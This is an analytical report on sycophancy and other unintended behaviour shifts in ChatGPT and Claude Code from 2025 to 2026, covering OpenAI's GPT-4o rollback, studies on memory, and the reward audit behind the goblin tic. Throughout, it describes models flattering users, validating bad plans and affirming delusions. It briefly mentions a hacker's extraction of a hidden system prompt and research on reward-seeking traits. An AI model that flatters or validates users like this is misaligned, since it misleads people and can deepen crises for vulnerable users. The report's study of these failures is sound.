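OpenAI monitored the launch for two days and concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a quick fix. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden prompt from before and after the change. The old version included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The new one included instructions to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

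OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o on Monday 28 April, and the process took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on Tuesday afternoon that free users had the older model back and that paying users would follow. OpenAI published its first post-mortem that day and a longer one on 2 May.

### What the checks measured

The second post-mortem and the New York Times investigation together give a fairly complete picture of what OpenAI knew before launch.

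| Check | Result for HH | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including on behaviour | None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Among the highest scores of the candidates | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| A/B test | Users preferred HH and came back more often | It could not separate useful answers from flattering ones |
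| Expert hands-on testing | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers |

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, already stated that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", as Fortune noted. But OpenAI had no launch test for this rule, and its ongoing research on mirroring and emotional reliance was not yet part of the launch process either. Its safety evaluations included questions about suicide and health, but a model can answer a direct question about suicide well and still encourage a user's delusion over many turns.

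The accounts of the hands-on testing differ. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some had been more concerned about a change in tone and style. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries described a Slack channel about sycophancy. Both can be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results. But in OpenAI's account, managers failed to interpret a vague warning, while in the employees' account, staff had identified the fault and were overruled.

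Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI did not already have its own. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), by Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, raises the question of what such a test would have shown. A test that checks whether a model repeats a user's factual error might have missed HH's tendency to praise bad plans. Neither post-mortem gives a sycophancy score for HH or the version before it, so the size of the trait shift is unknown outside OpenAI.

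### OpenAI's explanation

According to the second post-mortem, the update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. The feedback change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, which fits the evidence on human ratings, and that this probably amplified the shift. OpenAI does not describe the primary signal or disclose the weight given to any signal.

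The earlier invented business-plan example shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do damage together. Suppose user approval starts with a weight of 0.25, and three changes each raise that weight by 0.05. The starting model flatters one time in ten, and the drift penalty is 0.05 as before.

| Changes applied | Weight on approval | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
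| None | 0.25 | 1.5% |
| One | 0.30 | 3.2% |
| Two | 0.35 | 6.9% |
| All three | 0.40 | 14% |

Each change multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.04/0.05), or about 2.2, so all three together multiply them by about 11. A team that tests one change alone sees flattery rise by less than two percentage points, which is easy to miss or dismiss as noise. The three separately measured effects would add up to about five points, but making all three changes raises flattery by more than twelve. This happens without any special interaction between the changes, because each addition to the reward multiplies the odds.

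This makes OpenAI's account plausible but doesn't confirm it. The company called it an "early assessment" and published no experiment that separates the causes. A good experiment would be to train versions of the update that each leave out one change, then run the same sycophancy test on all of them. The three changes give eight combinations, and OpenAI presumably already had models for several of them, because it had tested the changes individually. Outsiders could not run this experiment because HH was available only through ChatGPT, not to developers, and they lost access to it after the rollback.

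It is also unclear whether OpenAI was using thumbs data this way for the first time. Willison was surprised that it seemed to be, since it had collected the data for years. But OpenAI's first post-mortem described thumbs feedback as one of the ways it ordinarily teaches models to apply its rules. A Wall Street Journal report from February 2026, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, adds that OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. The thumbs data may therefore have strengthened an existing pressure toward answers that users prefer.

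Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who examined HH during the rollback found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, a simpler diagnosis than the published one. Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used user feedback. These statements support the central role of feedback, but they come from the same company and rest on the same unpublished analysis.

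### Was it the system prompt?

Some early evidence suggested that the instruction to match the user's vibe caused the problem. McLaughlin wrote that OpenAI had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found an antidote. Willison at first blamed the instruction, but later added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed it was not the cause and that other observers had noticed it in the prompt much earlier. It was in ChatGPT's prompt by 27 March, the day OpenAI announced the previous version, so both versions had the instruction and it cannot by itself explain a difference between them.

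It could still have made the difference larger. A model trained more heavily on approval might adapt to the user's tone more than its predecessor did when instructed to, for example by matching a user's excitement about a bad idea. Running both models with both prompts would test this, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

OpenAI said that the new prompt reduced much of the harm. This doesn't prove that the old prompt caused it, because an instruction to avoid flattery can suppress a habit that came from training. According to The Decoder (2025), former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin doubted that prompting alone could easily undo such a habit. OpenAI evidently did not think the new prompt was enough, since it began the full rollback the next day.

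### Was it memory?

OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State University studied this question in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). They recruited 38 students from American colleges, who asked a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini their usual questions for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each.

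The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten everyday conflicts, adapted from the same Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. They again chose cases in which the community had blamed the poster. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done something wrong. They tested each model in three conditions: without context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile that a model had produced from that history. The table gives the rate of sycophantic answers without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, for each kind of context.

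| Model | No context | Full history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In the first three models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the full history, although it contained less information. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information the model has about the user. If the same holds for GPT-4o, its saved memories may have done more harm because its system prompt also included an instruction to adapt to the user.

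Sycophancy also rose when the researchers supplied unrelated conversations of the same length, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the increase did not depend on information about the user. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an article from MIT's computer science department, Jain comments that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content. The students also rated explanations of political topics by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini. The explanations reflected a student's own views more closely only when the model could infer those views from the conversations.

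The study makes it credible that memory contributed to the April problem, but it can't show that it did. GPT-4o was not one of the models giving advice, though an August 2024 version served as the judge and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of answers. The users were a small group, all students, and the result for GPT-5.1 shows that a model can have access to a memory profile without becoming more agreeable.

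The findings also suggest a reason offline evaluations could have missed the problem. Sending a fixed prompt to a model with no history measures roughly what the table's first column shows. If memory raised sycophancy in HH as it did in Gemini 2.5 Pro, such a test would have seriously underestimated the sycophancy regular users saw. OpenAI has not said whether its evaluations included saved memories.

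### The restored version was sycophantic too

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was evidently the update announced on March 27. OpenAI described GG's responses as more balanced than HH's. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the sycophantic versions, and the Wall Street Journal also found that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback. Altman himself had written at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. According to the New York Times investigation, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

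Returning to an older model version brings back all of its traits, so a company can't use a rollback to remove a single trait from the newer one. GG remained the default until August, when it was replaced by GPT-5, which validated users less. The release notes record only one other change to GPT-4o in the meantime, which concerned image generation.

In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI didn't release GG until late that month, so at least some of those conversations probably took place with an earlier version. HH therefore looks like a large step in a shift that had already been going on for months. OpenAI's explanation covers the change from GG to HH, but not how GG became sycophantic. A likely reason is that OpenAI had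 long used people's preferences to train GPT-4o, though nobody has tested this explanation on these versions.

### The mental health cases

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters did not assign the cases to particular versions, and the April update was available to the general public for only a few days, so the total does not measure the harm from that update. Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March, before the update was released, and died in April.

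The count also doesn't measure how often ChatGPT causes a crisis. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, and some of them would have become ill without it. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate indicates how many people in serious difficulty may use a chatbot, but not how many became worse because of it. The Human Line Project, a support group, told the Wall Street Journal that most of the 300 cases of delusion it had compiled involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model for most of the relevant period, so it would appear in most cases even if it were no more harmful than other models.

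There is better evidence that the model's behaviour could make a crisis worse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT assured a woman in Maine that she could communicate with spirits from another dimension, and told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, later found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although their comparison does not measure how many people GPT-4o harmed. Weakening safeguards are another possible fault besides sycophancy, since OpenAI acknowledged after the Raine lawsuit that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

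A marketer in Arizona told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions after OpenAI decided to retire the model. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, partly because the company found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to people briefed on the decision. By then a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and, in at least one case, a killing. The courts had yet to rule on the lawsuits' claims about what caused these events.

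In an autumn 2024 study, OpenAI and MIT recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use need not be the cause, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. But the result undermines the assumption that more frequent use means a better product, and one of the measures on which HH had won was whether users came back daily.

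### What OpenAI promised to change

In its first post-mortem, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it uses feedback, to steer training and system prompts away from sycophancy, and to let users choose among several default personalities. The second contained a longer list of changes to how it approves models:

- Treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and a poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
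- Add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process.
- In some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase and give direct feedback before release.
- Give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests, and measure better whether models follow the Model Spec.
- Announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI also said it would treat personal advice as a more important part of its safety work, because it had realised how many people now relied on ChatGPT for it.

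OpenAI's commitment to let qualitative evidence block a launch most directly addresses the April decision, because only a qualitative check had caught the problem. But this commitment is hard to verify from outside. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's experts noted that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes, without technical details, and had not arranged independent verification. They also asked who had approved the update and what score would have stopped it.

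Most of the promises concern testing and approval, but the one about long-term satisfaction is about what OpenAI trains for. Training for long-term satisfaction could correct for answers that please at first and disappoint later, if the company measures whether people were better off. If it measures continued use instead, a model that makes people dependent would score well. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the New York Times that the company looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. In October 2025, Turley warned staff that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

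## Later changes of tone, length and speed in ChatGPT and Claude Code (2025–2026)

After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's tone, response length and thinking time. In early 2026 Anthropic made similar adjustments to Claude Code, its assistant for programmers. The goals were as vague as "intuitive" had been. Several changes led to complaints, and the company responsible responded with another change a few weeks later.

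### A change of length and a rise in content flags

The first correction was to o4-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers. In early June 2025 OpenAI released a new version to improve the length of the model's responses. Less than a week later, on 6 June, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing this version because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, which presumably mark text that may break its rules.

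OpenAI did not disclose how many more flags there were, which rules they concerned, or whether it had wanted longer or shorter answers. The increase may simply have come from longer answers. If a filter wrongly flags one sentence in a thousand, it will flag about 1% of ten-sentence answers and 1.5% of fifteen-sentence answers, an increase of half. Training for length could also have made the model more willing to write things it used to refuse. Counting flags per sentence would help distinguish these explanations.

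OpenAI noticed the side effect in June through a metric because it happened to be something the company already measured, whereas in April its metrics had looked good and people had objected.

### GPT-5 and the "Code Orange"

In August 2025, ChatGPT's default model changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which OpenAI had worked to make less sycophantic. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* ("An era is ending"), a Hungarian news report from October 2026, gives OpenAI's own measurements. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to below 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI's release notes contain no comparable figures for later changes of tone.

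Some users found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend. Others were relieved, including a VICE reporter who tests chatbots for work and wanted answers from ChatGPT without the attempts to "pal around". OpenAI had meant to reduce validation but probably did not set out to make the model cold. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that validation and warmth can in principle be separated. There is no published measure of warmth for GPT-5 or its predecessor, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much colder GPT-5 was or how much of the reaction came from people who missed being agreed with.

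OpenAI also estimated that, besides the 0.07% of users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company might be understating the risk, since studies have suggested that 5 to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. But OpenAI counted people whose conversations already showed signs of illness, while the professionals were describing people whom constant validation might affect.

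On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the version that answers without long reasoning, to recognise distress and calm conversations down. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, said GPT-5 still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

By mid-October, Altman was ready to make ChatGPT friendlier again. He said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers could now choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to staff, describing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and setting a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. On 27 October, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

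Staff therefore had a target for daily use and a rule against one of the reasons people might use ChatGPT daily. They could meet the target without breaking the rule if people came back because the answers were useful.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November with a chattier tone. The VICE reporter's first impression was that it was more casual without being sycophantic. At the start of December, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo that delayed other products and called for more work on ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Personalisation was a known risk, because Jain and colleagues had found that memory profiles made several models much more agreeable. Speed also has a drawback, because a reasoning model that answers sooner usually spends less time reasoning.

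### Tone and thinking time in 2026

The release notes for the first half of 2026 describe five changes to the style of ChatGPT's Instant models.

| Date | Model | What OpenAI wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 | A more conversational default personality that adapts its tone to the context |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 | A more measured and grounded tone, with the most important information first |
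| 3 March | GPT-5.3 | Fewer dead ends, caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 | A better tone in follow-ups and fewer teaser-style phrases |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 | Easier reading and fewer answers that are too long or full of bullet points |

OpenAI made the January change through the system prompt. The February change also reached the API, which developers use to build the models into their own software, so OpenAI probably changed the model itself. OpenAI did not say why it moved from "conversational" to "measured" in under three weeks. The second change was not necessarily a correction of the first, since a model can be both.

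With GPT-5.3, OpenAI cut caveats that it thought interrupted the conversation. Training a model to write fewer caveats could remove useful warnings that an answer may be wrong, along with padding. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 was more accurate, but not whether it still included these warnings where they were needed. The company also acknowledged that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks" and said the update directly reflected user feedback.

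Thirteen days later OpenAI reduced what it called teaser-style phrasing in ChatGPT's answers, such as "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". TechRound describes these endings as cliffhanger hooks. A user has to send another message to get the promised information, so a reward for continued conversation would favour them. But the device is also common in writing on the internet, and OpenAI hasn't explained where ChatGPT's version came from or whether GPT-5.3 introduced it.

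The company's list of examples also included "If you want…", which can begin an ordinary offer of help. Reading the follow-up answers and judging how much of their content belonged in the original answer would be a better check than counting phrases.

OpenAI also shortened the time its reasoning models spent on an answer. On 10 January it reduced thinking time in the Standard and Light settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update accidentally reduced thinking time in the Extended setting. OpenAI made another small cut to Standard on 3 February and restored Extended the next day, 25 days after lowering it. By choosing Extended, users had shown that they would rather wait for a better answer, so the average preference for speed was a poor guide to what they wanted. OpenAI gave no figures for how the shorter times affected accuracy.

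### Two trade-offs and a bug in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) is more detailed than OpenAI's notes. Programmers had complained for weeks that Claude Code was getting worse, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. Two were deliberate trade-offs with larger downsides than the company expected, and the third was an ordinary bug.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Reported loss |
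|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests, with no figure |
| System-prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | 3% on one evaluation |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | No figure |

The effort setting determines roughly how long Claude thinks. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Medium effort was much faster on most tasks and used less of each customer's allowance, and Anthropic judged the small loss of quality acceptable. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting easier to see and change, but most people left it on medium.

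That number alone could have misled a team into thinking users were content, because people often keep a default when they haven't noticed it or don't know its drawbacks. After more complaints, Anthropic restored high effort as the default and called the earlier change "the wrong tradeoff".

A feature called "adaptive thinking" may also have contributed to the complaints. It lets the model decide how much to reason about each task instead of using a fixed budget. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told users that Opus 4.6 had introduced it in early February, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's post-mortem doesn't discuss it, so its role is unclear.

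Anthropic introduced the brevity instruction with Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write a lot. It told the model to keep its text between tool calls (the steps in which it runs a program or edits a file) to 25 words, and its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. When it later tested the prompt on a broader set of evaluations, it found a 3% drop on one of them for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

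Anthropic had already noted that writing at length made Opus 4.7 better at hard problems. Some of the text between tool calls may serve as working notes, in which case a word limit would remove part of the model's reasoning along with unnecessary text. Word counts had seemed a safe proxy for "less verbose", which sounded like a goal about style. Although no training was involved, the result resembles cases in which training on a proxy damaged something the proxy didn't measure.

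A 3% drop is also easy to miss. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 500 coding tasks, its scores on two runs will differ by at least three percentage points about three times in ten. Anthropic did not name the evaluation or give its size, so the figure is better evidence that performance fell than of how far it fell.

The bug arose when Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The program was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, but a coding error made it do so again on every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and became forgetful and repetitive. Correct code would have done what Anthropic intended, so the problem did not come from a vague goal or a bad proxy.

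Programmers using Claude Code had difficulty telling these causes apart because the changes affected different users at different times and together looked like a general decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The dates of complaints also do little to separate the causes. Fortune's article about the anger over Claude's performance appeared on 14 April, after Anthropic had reversed the first change and fixed the bug but before it added the brevity instruction.

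### Tracing and undoing a change

Anthropic found the harmful instruction through ablation, removing one part of a system and measuring what changes. This is practical for a system prompt because the prompt is a list of sentences and the model stays the same. For a prompt with 40 lines, a team needs 41 rounds of evaluation, one with the full prompt and one with each line missing. These rounds can still miss harm that arises only from two lines together, and Anthropic found that the brevity instruction was harmful "in combination with other prompt changes". Testing every pair would take another 780 rounds.

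Tracing a change made by training is much harder, because a finished model has no line that corresponds to a reward weight. Training another model without one ingredient costs far more than another round of evaluation, and two training runs can differ by chance.

Deleting an instruction restores the product's earlier behaviour exactly. Anthropic removed the brevity limit this way four days after introducing it, but OpenAI could not undo the GPT-4o update by deleting an instruction.

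But because an instruction is easy to change, companies may test it less thoroughly than a new model. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every model for each change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised to put changes that might reduce intelligence through a trial period and a gradual release, and to have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

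Instructions and default settings are also specific to a product. None of the three problems affected developers who used Claude through the API, so a researcher testing it that way in March would not have found them. Most evaluations use the API because it is easier to automate and control, but *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) finds that sycophancy differs between APIs and consumer chat interfaces.

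### Measurements up to late 2026

Anthropic has published figures from real conversations, which avoid this problem. The company used an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to a passage Willison quoted in May 2026. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise was proportionate to the merit of an idea. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Answers on these subjects often can't be checked against facts, and users may strongly hope for a particular reply. The figures can't be compared with OpenAI's 6%, which comes from different prompts and a different definition.

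*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is the widest comparison of models. It tested 102 models from 17 companies with 60 standard opening messages about economic decisions, each leaning toward one of two choices. Sycophancy showed no upward trend over time. An average across companies can hide a large change at one of them, such as the drop OpenAI reported for GPT-5, but the result is evidence against the idea that competition is steadily making chatbots more flattering.

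In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of the period. They found that 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger, including the finding that models praise something more when the user has said they like it.

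Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had expired, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, so the growth in inflated praise does not mean that models have become more sycophantic in general. A developer can easily test whether a model abandons correct answers by asking a factual question and then objecting to the answer. Inflated praise for a poem or a business plan is harder to score, because the developer first needs to know how good the work is. This difference may explain why inflated praise grew while the other form of sycophancy faded, although Queen and Zou did not test the explanation.

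Chatbots that withstand a single objection may still yield to sustained pressure. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M University in which chatbots at first rejected an obvious falsehood, such as a flat Earth, but gave in after a few more turns. The university added that AI companies have made substantial changes since the study.

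OpenAI is still working on the problem. In August 2026, it clarified in the Model Spec how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. In October, PCWPlus reported that the company was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to disagree with users when there was reason to. PCWPlus's figures compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, so they describe progress made by August 2025, not the effect of any new work.

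### Over-correction or changing complaints?

A company has over-corrected if fixing one fault creates another about as bad. The Claude Code changes come closest to this. Anthropic first shortened waits and later shortened answers, but each change reduced quality, and Anthropic reversed both.

The evidence on ChatGPT's tone is much weaker, partly because the published sycophancy figures count how often a model wrongly agrees with users but not how often it wrongly disagrees. On a hypothetical test with 100 questions where the user is wrong and 100 where the user is right, an older model might wrongly agree 15 times and wrongly disagree twice, while its successor wrongly agrees 6 times and wrongly disagrees 11 times. The sycophancy score would improve by 60%, but both models would make 17 mistakes. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 could reflect a real improvement or a similar shift from one error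 to the other. Measuring how often the models disagree with users who are right would show which.

Complaints cannot replace such a test, because different people complain after each change. In April 2025 users complained about ChatGPT's flattery, and in August others complained that they missed it. Complaints can also continue after a model has improved. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users still find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, although the reporter's five tests suggested otherwise.

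Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests a reason why complaints might come from both directions. Its 1,500 participants made decisions about, for example, investing money or sharing it with a stranger, some alone and some after talking to a chatbot. The standard chatbot was already sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. When the researchers instructed it to be more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

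Cheng and colleagues had found that people preferred flattering answers, but they compared flattery with criticism. The two results are compatible if most people like some agreement but dislike a lot of it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best. If so, a company that follows user feedback would move back toward that level whenever its models became too agreeable or not agreeable enough, producing a sequence of updates much like the one in OpenAI's release notes.

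That level may not be the best one for users, though in this experiment it did less harm than experts feared. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further toward the choice they already favoured. Instead, talking to the standard version brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Even the more sycophantic version did not drive them further apart than having no chatbot. Participants seem to have picked up useful information and allowed for the flattery. But these were short conversations about set tasks, so they are a poor guide to what happens when someone in distress talks to a chatbot every day for months.

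## ChatGPT's Nerdy personality and the spread of goblin metaphors (2025–2026)

In late 2025, ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy". Its system prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Playfulness is as vague a product goal as intuitiveness, and OpenAI used a separate reward signal to train its models to be playful. Over several versions, the models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, which nobody had asked for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit from the first complaints back to that reward, in more detail than the company gave for the GPT-4o update.

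### From a complaint to a word count

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started looking for specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the search. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

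OpenAI was not especially alarmed. The 175% increase alone gives little reason for alarm, because it could mean a rise from 4 to 11 mentions per million answers or from 4 to 11 per hundred. The company did not say how often "goblin" had appeared before the increase. It also thinks the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

A few months later, with GPT-5.4, both staff and users noticed a larger increase. A second analysis found that the Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The remaining 97.5% of responses contained the other 33.3%, so the number of mentions per response was about 78 times as high with the Nerdy setting:

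(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Suppose 100,000 responses contain 300 mentions. The 2,500 Nerdy responses would have 200 of them, or one for every 12 or 13 responses, and the rest would have about one per thousand. A user who never chose Nerdy could easily miss a habit that someone who always chose it would see often.

OpenAI argued that if the goblin metaphors had come from an internet trend, they would have spread more evenly across settings. That is reasonable, but their concentration in the Nerdy personality doesn't show that training was responsible. Almost any model will produce playful metaphors when its prompt demands playful language, and OpenAI accepted that the prompt explained part of the pattern. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games.

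The November figures also do not prove that the habit had spread to other settings. If mentions across ChatGPT rose from 100 a day to 275, and Nerdy already produced two thirds of the 275, the other settings produced about 92. That is fewer than the original 100, so the rise could have come from Nerdy users alone. OpenAI did not publish Nerdy's share for November, and its case for a wider spread relies on later evidence.

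### The audit of the rewards

To learn whether training had encouraged the words "goblin" and "gremlin", OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers that models had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, it checked how the reward signals had scored answers with and without either word. Comparing answers across different tasks could have been misleading. If fantasy stories tended to get high scores, for example, goblins would be associated with high scores even if no reward favoured the word.

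The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out from the others. In 76.2% of the datasets, it scored answers with creature words higher than answers without them.

This figure shows how consistent the preference was but not how strong. OpenAI gave neither the size of the bonus nor the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creature words. If each dataset were equally likely to favour or disfavour the words, 16 or more would favour them about once in 75 tries. Among 20 reward signals with no real preference, at least one would reach that level by chance almost a quarter of the time. But OpenAI already suspected its personality training because the mentions were concentrated in the Nerdy setting, so luck is an unlikely explanation for this signal.

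It is less clear which feature of the answers raised their scores. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures. But an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the higher reward may have been for its overall playfulness. A simple test would be to replace "goblin" with an ordinary word, leave the rest of the answer unchanged and score it again. OpenAI did not report a test of this kind.

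The habit would have spread in much the same way whether the bonus went to creature words themselves or to general playfulness, since training also makes a word more common when it merely accompanies high-scoring answers. But if general playfulness earned the bonus, penalising only creature words might soon lead the model to another mannerism. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, which suggests that the habit was never tied to one word.

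### How a small bonus makes a rare word common

The formula for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, introduced in the first section, shows how little encouragement a word needs. Let p be the share of answers to a prompt that contain a goblin, and let s = 1/β be the strength of the optimisation. Differentiating the formula gives

rate of change of p, as s increases = p(1 − p) × (average reward with goblins − average reward without)

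OpenAI's audit checked the sign of the last factor. While p is small, p(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so the word's frequency grows by a constant percentage for each unit of optimisation, like compound interest. With the drift penalty of 0.05 used in the earlier examples, a steady advantage of 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 1 multiplies the frequency of a rare word by e^(0.05/0.05), or about 2.7, which is close to the rise in November. A person comparing two answers might never notice a difference of 0.05 points.

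*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines more generally why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies scheming and other misbehaviour in AI models, wrote it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, expresses these pressures as quantities that can be measured and compared, whereas earlier discussion relied mostly on verbal arguments. They tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

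Apollo Research wants to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a simple mathematical model to study one trait, reward-seeking, in which an AI reasons about what will earn a high score. It hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the mathematical model, reward-seeking can dominate after sufficiently diverse training even if it is very rare at the start.

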